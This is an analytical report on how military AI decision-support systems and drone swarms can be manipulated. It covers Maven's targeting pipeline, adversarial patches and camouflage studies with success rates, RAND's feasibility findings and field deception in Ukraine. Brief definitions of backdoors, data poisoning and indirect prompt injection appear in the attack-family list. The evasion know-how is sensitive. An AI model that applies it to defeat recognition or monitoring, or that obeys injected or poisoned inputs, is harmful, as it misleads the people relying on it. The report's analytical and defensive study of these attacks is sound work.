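# Adversarial manipulation of military AI decision-support systems and drone swarms

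## What are these systems, and what does it mean to manipulate them?

Adversarial manipulation of a military AI system means feeding it false or altered material so that it keeps running but gives wrong results. An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses AI to gather and interpret information and to recommend assessments, targets or courses of action to the person making the decision. A drone swarm is a group of drones that adjust their actions to one another without a person steering each one. By late 2026 the United States had used an AI-DSS in a campaign against thousands of targets. The swarms known to have reached combat by then were small, often a few drones under one operator.

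Until recently, deceiving an enemy in war meant fooling people. War on the Rocks' *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (2019) illustrated how this has changed with a story about a US tank brigade. In the story, an opponent causes a computer-vision targeting system to classify grenade flashes as cannon fire, and the crews shoot at their own side two miles away. The story is based on a real friendly-fire incident, though the tanks in that incident had no computer vision.

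Decision-support systems and drone swarms need separate treatment. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another. The same is true of attacks. A forged document may mislead software that reads intelligence reports but have no effect on a drone keeping its place in a formation.

### One recommendation, from sensor to order

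*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) by six functions. It takes in many kinds of data and organises them into a knowledge base, generates information suited to each user's job, and lets users build their own displays. It also automates steps that follow a decision, shares the knowledge base with other authorised users, and exchanges data directly with other military systems.

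The best-documented decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US armed forces. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. The most detailed public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. It lets readers follow a single recommendation through the system, such as one to strike an opponent's missile launcher hidden near a road.

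A decision-support system starts with data from sensors and reports. A satellite photographs a road, a drone films it, a receiver picks up radio traffic, and perhaps someone living nearby posts online about military vehicles. In 2024, the Maven deployment at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen considerably since.

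In the next step, recognition, computer-vision models search the images for objects of interest and label what they find. On a Maven user's screen, a possible target in a video feed appears inside a yellow box, and analysts can confirm or reject the label. The models are sensitive to conditions even when nobody interferes with them. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, recounts that soldiers testing Maven saw an algorithm's performance drop when the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

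At the fusion stage, the software gathers the photograph, the radio intercept and other reports that seem to concern the same object, and places them on one map. Before Maven, people did this by hand across eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, quoted by CSIS. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said analysts once spent 97 percent of their time collecting data. Fusion is also where agreement between sources starts to count as evidence. That agreement is strong evidence if the sources are independent and worthless if they all trace back to one false claim, but the map may look the same in either case.

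The launcher then joins a ranked list of targets. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives a worked example in which each target on the list has a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to nearby civilians. A second ranking covers the means of attack. Maven's recommendation algorithm can propose and rank the available aircraft or weapons, and users can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.

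The officer finally sees a map, some boxes and a short list of options. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have added a way to question the system in ordinary language, and a former Maven technology chief said that they can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the system has already framed the decision before the person takes any part in it. An officer can reject a bad option but will have trouble noticing if the software left out a good one.

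Finally, a commander, often with a legal adviser, approves or rejects the strike. After approval, the Army's version of Maven can send the target data and fire order directly to an artillery unit's computer system, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe. This prevents typing errors but also removes a chance for someone to recheck the coordinates. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to reach a thousand decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

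Maven made its reputation in Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Probasco's paper leaves out the details of the system because it is in operational use, so the comparison is evidence of reduced staffing but reveals little about accuracy. The exercises also ended in live fire against practice targets, which is an easier test than facing an enemy who is trying to deceive.

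The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about ten times as many as CSIS considers possible before the system existed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, and senior officials who said that Maven helped identify the priority targets and choose the weapons. It is hard to establish from outside how much of this the AI contributed. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), and a high strike rate does not show how many strikes hit the right target.

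Maven has nonetheless spread quickly. Every US combatant command held Maven licences by early 2026, and CSIS estimates about 80,000 users, up from 20,000 in May 2025. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. Ukraine has its Delta system, and China is experimenting with tactical and strategic AI-DSS. Israel has used Lavender, which uses data such as phone records and changes of address to score people as possible threats, and Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The same approach can be applied to whole plans as well as targets. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose software that would fuse intelligence, predict the enemy's likely moves, draft options and test them in simulated battles before a commander chooses.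 They warn that an early mistake in analysing the enemy leads to plans built on the wrong prediction.

All of these systems rely on large amounts of data, which accounts for much of the security problem. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a cycle in which more data makes the tools more useful, and users of more useful tools then ask for further sources, including social media and commercial feeds. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* adds that each source that makes an AI-DSS more useful also leaves it more exposed.

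### How a swarm works, and which ones exist

Each drone in a swarm repeats a loop for as long as it flies, often many times a second, rather than following a single recommendation. It senses its own position, speed and surroundings. It shares its state, usually in a short radio message that gives its position, heading or current task. It then computes its next action from its own readings and its neighbours' messages, and moves.

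Group behaviour can come from a simple rule. Suppose each drone turns halfway towards the average heading its neighbours report. If a drone is flying at 90 degrees and its two neighbours report 100 and 110, the average is 105, so it turns to 97.5. Its neighbours then use that figure in their next round. After enough rounds, the whole group flies in nearly the same direction, although no drone has a plan for the group. Engineers use the term consensus for this process, in which members agree on a shared value, such as a heading or a target, by exchanging messages.

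Drones can share out targets in a similar way. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article carried by The Straits Times, describes Nemyx, swarming software from the American company Auterion. Drones running it attack targets in order of priority, and if one is lost, another takes over its target. A drone's silence is therefore also information, because the others change their behaviour in response.

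Drones in a swarm exchange messages, unlike those in a mass launch. *Drone Swarms* (2026), from the Ukrainian defence news site Militarnyi, criticises reporters for calling any large raid a swarm. A hundred drones on pre-programmed routes are a salvo. Drones can also follow a synchronised plan without communicating, which looks much like a swarm from the ground. In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine struck Russian bomber bases with 117 small drones that it had placed deep inside Russia. The coordination came entirely from 18 months of human planning. Drones that never exchange messages cannot pass an error along, so an opponent has to deceive each of them separately or corrupt the plan before launch.

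By this standard, the systems armies had fielded by late 2026 were modest. Israel used a swarm in Gaza in 2021 to look for rocket crews, though it is unclear how the drones communicated. The Ukrainian firm Swarmer had its first reported success in September 2025 with one scout and two bombers. The operator finds a target with the scout, and the bombers engage it automatically. The company has since tested groups of up to 25. Pasika, from Sine Engineering in Lviv, lets small attack drones fly themselves to a chosen area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator assigns targets. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years off, mainly because the radio networks are hard to scale up.

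Other systems are borderline cases under this definition. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a cargo system in use at the front in November. The operator marks an area, and the software calculates routes for the whole group so that the drones do not collide. The drones fly without satellite navigation until the operator takes manual control for the last minutes. The planning software seems to do most of the coordination, with little communication between drones.

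Russia's V2U attack drones coordinate by wing colour. Each drone in a group has wings of a different colour, which fixes its place in the queue of targets. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over the first one's target. However, a drone that loses sight of its predecessor may jump the queue and pull its followers along with it. One drone's misreading can therefore make the whole group act wrongly without any attack, even though the design does not depend on radio messages. The V2U can also recognise targets and guide itself, and it resists electronic warfare, according to *Defence forces shot down Russian V2U UAV equipped with artificial intelligence*, a report on the Ukrainian site Censor.NET.

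Russia's larger claims deserve more doubt. TASS's *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses* relays an article from the Russian defence ministry's journal. The article says that in February 2026, autonomous groups of 20 to 30 Geran-2 drones, the Russian-built version of Iran's Shahed, divided up the roles of scout, decoy and striker and overloaded Ukrainian defences by 300 to 400 percent. In August 2026, Militarnyi found no public evidence of hundreds of Shaheds reassigning targets among themselves. These statements could both be true, since they concern groups of different sizes. But a big enough salvo can overload air defences without any cooperation between drones, so the journal's figures do not show that the drones were cooperating.

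Russia has some of the components of a swarm. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes mesh networks in the long-range drones that strike Kyiv, which let the drones relay signals for one another. *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (UNN, 2026) reports the American analyst Rob Lee's view that Russia already uses AI on its Geran and Molniya drones, but that their automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors. These two components are not enough to make a swarm, but an opponent can attack either one.

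### Wrong results and no results

Researchers sort the attacks on such systems into a few families, and the names recur throughout the subject.

- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model misreads it. A vehicle might carry markings that cause a recognition model to label it as something harmless.
- Data poisoning corrupts the data on which developers train a model, so that the trained model behaves wrongly. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the resulting errors can be subtle and hard to find afterwards.
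- A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so it can pass its tests.
- Indirect prompt injection plants text in material that a language model reads, and the model treats the text as an instruction. The carrier can be a document, an image or other outside content, as ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* explains.
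- Spoofing sends a false signal or message that the receiver accepts as real, such as a false satellite-navigation signal.
- Jamming drowns out a signal so that the receiver cannot use it.

Jamming differs from the other attacks because its direct effect is denial, meaning that all or part of the system stops working. A video feed goes blank or a drone loses its link, and the operators know something is wrong even if they cannot fix it. Manipulation leaves the system running but makes its outputs or actions wrong. The map still updates and the drones still fly in formation, so nobody has an obvious reason to switch to another method. Denial takes up the defender's time and equipment, but manipulation can also direct the defender's own weapons at the wrong place.

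An attacker can use denial to manipulate a system. Blocking one of an AI-DSS's sources gives the remaining sources more influence over the result, and one of those may be false. A drone that loses satellite navigation falls back on another way of finding its position, which an attacker may find easier to deceive.

Analysts disagree about how new these threats are. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, divides military AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and considers how an enemy could attack each by cyber, physical or electromagnetic means. It concludes that AI's vulnerabilities do not differ in kind from existing cyber risks but have graver consequences. A 2019 War on the Rocks article was more pessimistic, arguing that nobody can remove the weakness completely because operators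 may know what they meant a model to learn but cannot be sure what it has learned. The Atlantic Council's position seems right for spoofing and jamming, which are both much older than machine learning. It fits recognition models less well, because a programmer can usually repair an ordinary software flaw once someone has found it, whereas retraining a model on one misleading image does not guarantee that it will handle the next one correctly.

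A wrong result also does not prove that an attack took place. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026); the Arms Control Association puts the toll above 170. Media reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. US forces also nearly boarded a Chinese ship over a flawed intelligence report, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), and reports did not suggest enemy deception in that case either. Such cases show that false information can pass through the whole process. They also make an attack easier to hide, because investigators will find an innocent mistake easy to believe.

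### What an attacker needs

Many published attacks work well in a laboratory, where the researcher has a copy of the model, controls the lighting or the radio channel, and reads the result off a screen. An opponent in war has none of these advantages and must still gain access to the system or its inputs, learn how it works, deliver the attack under field conditions, and confirm that it worked.

The software of an AI-DSS is hard to access because a system like Maven runs on classified networks, but its inputs can be easy to reach. Its sensors watch ground that the opponent occupies, and anybody can post on the social media platforms that some systems collect data from. A swarm's inputs are the radio signals and scenery around it, so an attacker generally has to be within range while the drones are flying.

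For an attacker, knowing the system means knowing which models it uses, which sources feed it and how much each source counts. Little of this is public for Maven, and parts of it change. Anthropic's Claude has supplied Maven's language-model functions, but after a contract dispute in 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. CSIS could not say which company's model would replace it. Drones are easier to study in one respect, because some come down in enemy territory with their hardware and software on board.

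Many attacks that work in the laboratory fail in the field because they are hard to deliver. A painted pattern has to work from the height and angle at which a drone passes, in dust or low sun, and a false radio message has to arrive in the right format at the right moment. The 18th Airborne Corps's trouble with the weather shows that conditions can disrupt a recognition model, and the same conditions may also disrupt an attack on it.

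The requirement that people most easily forget is confirmation that the manipulation worked. An opponent who has tried to hide a launcher from an AI-DSS sees only that no strike has come. The deception may have worked, or a commander may have rejected the target or had no aircraft available. Without confirmation, the attacker cannot improve the method or safely base a plan on it. Effects on a swarm are easier to observe because anyone watching can see a formation scatter or turn, although the cause may still be unclear.

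These differences come from how the two systems are structured. An AI-DSS combines many sources into one recommendation, which a person reads. An attacker therefore has to get false information past the other sources and then past the reader, who may have minutes or hours and can ask for another photograph. False information that gets past both carries the authority of the whole system and may lead to a single, very large mistake. In a swarm, the drones make many small decisions, each in a fraction of a second and based on whatever their neighbours last reported. A single decision or the loss of a single drone matters little. But no person reviews each decision before the drones act, and by the time an operator sees the formation turn, they may have acted on the same false value dozens of times.

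## How can objects in the field fool the models that recognise targets?

An opponent can alter a recognition model's input without breaking into any computer. The input is a picture of the ground, and the opponent may control what stands there, how it is painted and what lies beside it. The opponent does not control the camera, its height or its angle, and most of the disagreement over whether such attacks work in war stems from that limit.

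### Why a small change can alter the answer

A recognition model receives an image as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. It combines these numbers into a score for every label it knows and outputs the label with the highest score. Training adjusts how the numbers are combined until the model works on labelled examples, but nothing in training makes the model rely on features a person would use, such as wheels or a gun barrel. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022), an essay for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre in Germany, describes classifiers that label an image of a school bus as an ostrich after changes to its pixels.

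An attacker who wants to cause such a mistake has an optimisation problem to solve. Call the original image x, the correct label y and the model f, and let L measure how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker looks for the change δ that does the following:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The bound ε is the most that any one pixel may change. If ε is small enough, a person sees no difference between the original image and the altered one.

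A toy model shows how such small changes can matter. The model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1 by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, then adds up the results. A positive total means "vehicle" and a negative total means "no vehicle". Suppose a photograph scores 0.6, and an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01, one percent of the brightness range, in whichever direction lowers the total. Each shift lowers the total by only 0.0001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 1, to −0.4, which changes the label to "no vehicle".

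In such a model, the largest possible effect is ε multiplied by the sum of the sizes of all the weights, so it grows with the number of pixels. Random noise of the same strength has a much smaller effect because its upward and downward shifts mostly cancel. In the toy model, it would typically move the total by about 0.01, a hundredth of the effect of the deliberate change. A model that works well with a grainy camera can therefore still be fooled by an opponent's deliberate changes.

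Real models are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but they respond to a small enough change in an image much as a weighted sum would. An attacker needs knowledge of the model to work out which direction to change each pixel. In a white-box attack, the attacker has a complete copy of the model, while in a black-box attack the attacker has none and builds a substitute, hoping that whatever misleads the substitute will also mislead the real model. Researchers call this effect transfer, and it happens often enough that keeping a model secret is only a partial defence.

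### From image files to painted roofs

In the field, an attacker using a sticker or paint can change only part of the scene, but can change that part as much as they like. The pattern also has to keep working while the camera moves.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, studied printed decals on vehicle roofs viewed from almost directly overhead. They designed the decals around three physical limits: the colours a particular printer can produce, the size of a flat panel on a real vehicle, and the detail a camera loses with height. In their main setting, one pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a decal two metres wide is only about 36 pixels across, however fine the printing. At twice the height, it would be about 18 pixels across with the same camera.

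In the simulations, the decal's success depended heavily on the height and angle of the view. Against one model that labels every pixel as vehicle or background, the decal succeeded in 69 percent of near-vertical views from 19 to 30 metres up, but in under 4 percent from 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, success fell from 29 percent within 10 degrees of straight down to zero beyond 60 degrees. Light made less difference, with success rates of 17 percent in the morning and 11 percent in the evening.

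Detectors, which draw a box around each whole vehicle, were much harder to fool. The decals hid only 3 to 7 percent of vehicles from them, and between half and nine tenths of that effect came from having any object of that size on the roof. Researchers who don't also test a plain sheet of the same size may attribute too much of the effect to the pattern.

Shrestha and colleagues also found that striking pictures of such attacks can mislead. When they fitted an unrestricted pattern to a single frame, the model lost 47 percent of the vehicle's pixels outside the area the pattern covered. An opponent who cannot choose the frame needs a pattern designed for every vehicle, height and position. That general pattern removed only 6.5 percent of the pixels outside its area, and a printable version removed 3 percent.

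They then printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that matched the simulated heights. The decal failed in all 21 trials within the simulated range, and its only success came at a closer distance than the simulation covered. The simulation had predicted a success rate of 12.1 percent, and even a decal with a true rate of 13.3 percent would fail 21 times in a row about one time in 20. There were therefore too few trials to show whether the decal never works in that range or works occasionally.

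Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, got larger effects with full-size cars. They placed printed patterns on and around three cars and filmed 7,351 frames from about 40 metres up beside a street and from a drone about 60 metres above a car park. The patterns cut the detector's average confidence to between 20 and 75 percent of its normal level. If a detector normally gives a car 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5, it would miss the car at the strongest result, about 0.18, but still report it at the weakest, about 0.68.

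In digital tests, strips laid around the car reduced the model's confidence by 86 percent, compared with 73 percent for a pattern on the roof. With real cars, the roof pattern generally worked better, probably because it moves with the car, while small placement errors and changes in viewpoint make strips on the ground less effective. Adding artificial fog, rain and snow during the design stage did not make the patterns more effective.

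This experiment favoured the attacker in two ways. Woo and Lee assumed the attacker had full knowledge of a single, older detector, YOLOv3, and they compared cars carrying patterns with bare cars. Their outdoor figures therefore include any effect a plain sheet would have had. In their digital tests, even a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's confidence by 29 percent.

Camouflage that covers a whole object avoids some of the problems of a small decal, because part of the pattern faces the camera from any side. Fang, Gong and colleagues, a team that included US Army researchers, tested this kind of camouflage in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026). They used image-generating AI to repaint vehicles in photographs so that they resembled their surroundings. Some of the photographs were taken from directly overhead. A standard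 accuracy score for detection fell by more than 38 percent, and the team reports that the camouflage also worked on detectors it was not designed for. These results come from edited photographs, however, and the team describes transfer to physical objects only as promising.

Clothing has produced the most impressive physical results. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports that patterned clothes hid pedestrians from a detector more than 90 percent of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that physical attacks can work, but a pedestrian near the camera fills far more pixels than a soldier seen from high overhead. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports strong results for clothing designed against reconnaissance drones, but calls the problem highly challenging because the geometry keeps changing and the light can be extreme.

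Tests described as "physical" can also be very modest. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) evaluated vehicle patterns in a driving simulator and then on 1:24-scale toy cars. Such a test shows that the pattern still works once printed, but it is little evidence of how the pattern would perform in dust or haze, or against a camera on a vibrating airframe.

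### RAND's case that hiding is harder than it looks

Military writers worried about these attacks before anyone had tried many of them outdoors. In *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a US Marine Corps thesis, Strom (2021) urged the Pentagon to invest in ways of deceiving enemy AI, based on a literature review and experiments with simulated data. In 2022, Alhajjar argued that the armed forces had underestimated the danger, because they would use AI mostly where the enemy has the most control over the surroundings.

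In December of that year, the research organisation RAND published a more reassuring study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022). It concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US Defense Department than academic papers imply. The study is four years old but still useful, because RAND examined what an enemy would have to do in practice and tested parts of the answer.

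Zhang and colleagues imagine US forces looking for one valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted communications. Software combines the three, and people check each detection. The enemy wants to stay hidden. The researchers left out decoys for lack of time and resources. They also left out attacks through computer networks, because an intruder able to alter pixels inside the system could do worse things.

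Their first experiment measured how much the attacker needs to know. A small image classifier was right 73 percent of the time on clean pictures. Its accuracy fell to 8 percent against an attacker with a perfect copy of it, and to 18 percent against one who knew neither its design nor its training data. This gap of only ten points fits poorly with the study's own summary, which lists high knowledge requirements as a main obstacle. The researchers warn that they used a deliberately simple model and tiny pictures, and that the attacker's substitute model may have closely resembled the target for that reason.

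The outdoor test supports their conclusion better. The team drove a Jeep across a remote property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They gave the attacker full knowledge of the three detectors. Patterns added digitally to the images cut detection to nearly zero. Printed patterns confused the detectors at low heights, and in one example the software identified the Jeep as two objects. Above about 100 feet (30 metres), the camera could no longer make out the pattern and the effect disappeared. A surveillance aircraft may be 250 kilometres away, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at that distance.

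They also argue that a pattern on a moving vehicle could fool the detector in 99 percent of video frames and still not prevent tracking. At 30 frames a second, the detector would find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough for tracking software to follow it. But the calculation assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, as they acknowledge in a note. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show nearly the same view, so a detector that misses the vehicle in one will probably miss it in the next. The gaps could last much longer than 3.3 seconds, at least until the viewing angle changes.

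Paint does not affect radar, so an attacker has to change how an object reflects radio waves. In a simulation, adding reflectors to vehicles in radar images reduced the detector's accuracy score from 57 to 32. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on images that contained reflectors raised its score to 56. The reflectors also appear as bright spots, which would attract an analyst's attention. Transmitters that insert false objects into a radar image could be more effective, but they would deceive people as well as software, so the weakness is in the radar, not the AI.

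In tests on intercepted speech, adding plain static or reducing a recording's sampling rate disrupted speaker-identification software more than a well-known adversarial attack, which adds noise too faint for a listener to notice. The software was right 82 percent of the time on unaltered Chinese recordings. The adversarial attack lowered this to 70 percent, static to 56 percent, and a reduced sampling rate to 32 percent. Making the recording quieter lowered it only to 75 percent.

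The comparison was somewhat unfair to the adversarial attack, whose inventors had designed it to make software transcribe the wrong words. Zhang and colleagues tested it on speaker identification, partly because they lacked suitable transcription models. In a separate check, it could succeed every time at its intended task when they fed the altered file directly to the software, but it failed when they played the sound into a microphone and sent it by radio. The main argument for ordinary methods is therefore that they survive transmission, but the study mentions newer adversarial attacks that had already worked over the air in quiet rooms.

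The study's strongest defence is to combine sensors. A printed pattern that hides a vehicle from a camera does not change its radar reflection or radio traffic, so the enemy would need three deceptions that worked at the same time and agreed with one another. Other types of sensor can still be fooled individually. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, cites earlier work in which special clothing misled person detectors that used thermal cameras.

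Combining data from several sensors badly can waste the advantage of having them. Zhang and colleagues examined the 2018 accident in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. An unusual object can confuse several sensors at once, so a majority vote among them may also be wrong. The researchers recommend software that keeps tracking an object even while its classification is in doubt.

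*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) later cited RAND to support a similar judgement that cyberattacks on the computers around an AI model are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model itself. This is true only if the attacker can get into those computers, which is difficult on a classified network.

### Patterns that carry over to other models

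Later research weakens the part of RAND's argument about knowledge. In the Fraunhofer study, researchers used one version of the YOLO detector to design patterns that look like ordinary splinter camouflage, then tested them on other versions from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12. The patterns covered the clothes of computer-generated people. On average, the detectors' accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.37 lower than with random patterns in the same colours. The difference ranged from 0.18 for the most robust detector to 0.51 for the least robust.

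All of these detectors belong to one family and had learned from the same public image collection, COCO, which makes *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* relevant to systems adapted from public models. Developers often adapt a public model, which is cheaper than training one from scratch. Woo and Lee built their detector this way, starting with COCO and then training on overhead pictures of cars. If several armies or manufacturers adapt the same public model, an opponent could prepare a pattern that fools the public version and hope that it fools all the adapted versions too.

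No direct evidence yet settles whether a pattern designed to fool a public model would also fool a military detector adapted from it. The Fraunhofer team tested the public models as published, without adapting them to military images. Woo and Lee attacked their adapted detector with full knowledge of it, so their test doesn't show whether an attacker who knew only the original public model would succeed. Exchanging the colour palette of the Fraunhofer patterns also largely cancelled their effect. Faded paint, mud or a camera with different colour settings might do the same.

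Transfer between less similar models looks unreliable. When Shrestha and colleagues tested their printable designs on models they had not optimised them for, the average success rate was 78 percent on one and 2 percent on another. An attacker without access to the target model could not know in advance which result to expect. RAND's black-box experiment found strong transfer, but only between small models and on simple pictures.

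The physical part of RAND's argument has held up better, at least at long range. A pattern still has to cover enough pixels, and a distant aircraft with several types of sensor remains very hard to fool. Small attack drones can be easier to fool because they may come within tens of metres, where the Jeep patterns worked and the simulated roof decals did best, and a cheap drone may carry only one camera. RAND's conclusion therefore applies more firmly to an AI-DSS fed by long-range surveillance than to a drone in the last seconds of its flight. There are still few public tests on full-size vehicles, and SABER, a programme of the US research agency DARPA, aims partly to test such attacks on AI under realistic conditions.

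### Paint, mannequins and decoys in Ukraine

Soldiers can confuse a recognition model without calculating anything. In 2026 Russian forces began painting supply trucks with black-and-white stripes as Ukraine stepped up drone strikes on roads up to 200 kilometres behind the front. According to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, experts think the stripes are meant to confuse the AI in drones such as the American-made Hornet.

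The stripes may work because they make a truck unlike the pictures that a model learned from. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that a person would easily see through the disguise, but that the model would need retraining on thousands of images of striped vehicles. The painters could then change the design, and the model would need retraining again. A truck with swirls has already appeared. Developers also have to limit how broadly a model recognises vehicles. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy pointed out that a model trained on military buses should not begin to detect school buses.

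This kind of camouflage needs much less knowledge than a calculated pattern, because the painter only has to guess what the training pictures looked like. Green trucks marked with a "Z" are a fair guess. Stripes are also coarse, so they stay visible from farther away than fine texture. But nobody has published figures on how many striped trucks escaped attack. Brave1, Ukraine's defence innovation programme, declined to discuss specifics and said that a human always authorises a strike, so the stripes may have to fool a person as well.

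There is better evidence for an older Russian trick. In 2023, pictures showed car tyres laid across the wings of parked bombers and other valuable aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres make it difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. Central Command itself used such models, though Moore gave no measurements.

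Decoys are meant to cause the opposite error, making the model detect a target that is not there. In November 2026, UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* described uniformed mannequins beside mock machine guns on pickup trucks along roads in occupied Ukraine. Real trucks of this kind carry mobile teams that shoot at drones. According to UNN, there are no reliable data on whether the mannequins work. Their purpose is also partly a guess, since Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* attributes the idea that they target AI to a Ukrainian monitoring channel.

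Ukraine uses decoys as well. The steel company Metinvest had supplied 250 replica guns and radars by August 2023, and in 2024 the head of Ukraine's air force said that Russian missiles had hit imitation Patriot launchers and aircraft. These reports suggest that decoys work, but they are weaker evidence that decoys fool AI, because people may well have chosen the targets.

*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026), a War on the Rocks article, makes the broadest case for deceiving automated systems. Maurin served in a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk. On 5 January 2025 he made a fake radio call, pretending to be in a particular trench. His side did not know who held it. Two minutes later, a drone overhead filmed two Russian soldiers and an apparent prisoner coming out of a bunker to search the trench, which revealed who held it. Unlike most attacks on recognition models, this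 deception could be confirmed immediately, because the drone filmed the enemy's reaction.

From this and later experience, Maurin argues that deception should target the whole chain of sensors, classifiers and decisions, not just the enemy commander. A decoy can create a false picture, and even if it fails, it may use up an analyst's attention or the software's capacity. Maurin has a commercial interest in this argument because he founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys. He saw people react to the call, but he describes the effect on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result".

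The economic part of his case has better evidence. Russia mixes unarmed decoy drones costing under $10,000 with armed ones, and according to some media accounts, decoys have made up half of the drones in its attacks. A Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones at about $2,500, which shifts the cost advantage to the defender. The attacker's savings may not carry over to classifiers, however. A missile fired at a decoy is gone, while software trained to recognise mannequins can reject the thousandth one at almost no cost. How much decoys can exhaust a system therefore depends on how often a person has to take a second look.

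### The same mistake in a fused picture and in a swarm

If camouflage causes a recognition model to miss a missile launcher, an AI-DSS may still put the launcher on the map using radio traffic or a radar image, but only if the software can raise an alarm on that evidence alone. Human reviewers may not catch the error either. In RAND's scenario, people check the detections, so they can examine a decoy that the model has flagged, but a missed launcher produces no detection and they may have no reason to look for it.

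A swarm may have no such second source. Its drones often run copies of one model and carry the same type of camera, so a pattern that fools one can fool the rest. Suppose each of ten drones has a one-in-ten chance of misreading a decoy. If their errors were independent, all ten would be wrong once in ten billion cases. But that chance approaches one in ten when the drones share a model and see the decoy from nearly the same position, so sending more of them adds very little protection.

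In practice, the drones would be somewhere between these extremes. They approach from different heights and directions, and the simulated roof decals lost most of their effect as the angle changed, so one drone may recognise what another misses. Whether that helps depends on how the swarm handles the disagreement. In Russia's V2U groups, a drone that misreads the scene can mislead the drones following it. A human operator could stop the error from spreading, but RFE/RL notes that Hornet-type drones could let one person supervise several at once, which leaves less time to examine each picture. These conclusions are inferred from the systems' design, not from a trial. Shrestha and colleagues and Woo and Lee each tested one view at a time, and neither study had several drones acting together on what they saw.

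## How can corrupted training data or models change the recommendations?

An opponent can paint a truck to change the image a recognition model receives. The opponent can also try to change what the model has learned, months or years before it processes that image. Data poisoning doesn't require access to the finished system, because the developers build the error into the model when they train it on the corrupted data. A false document given to a running model is a different attack, because it leaves the model unchanged.

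### Why accuracy tests catch some poisoning and miss the rest

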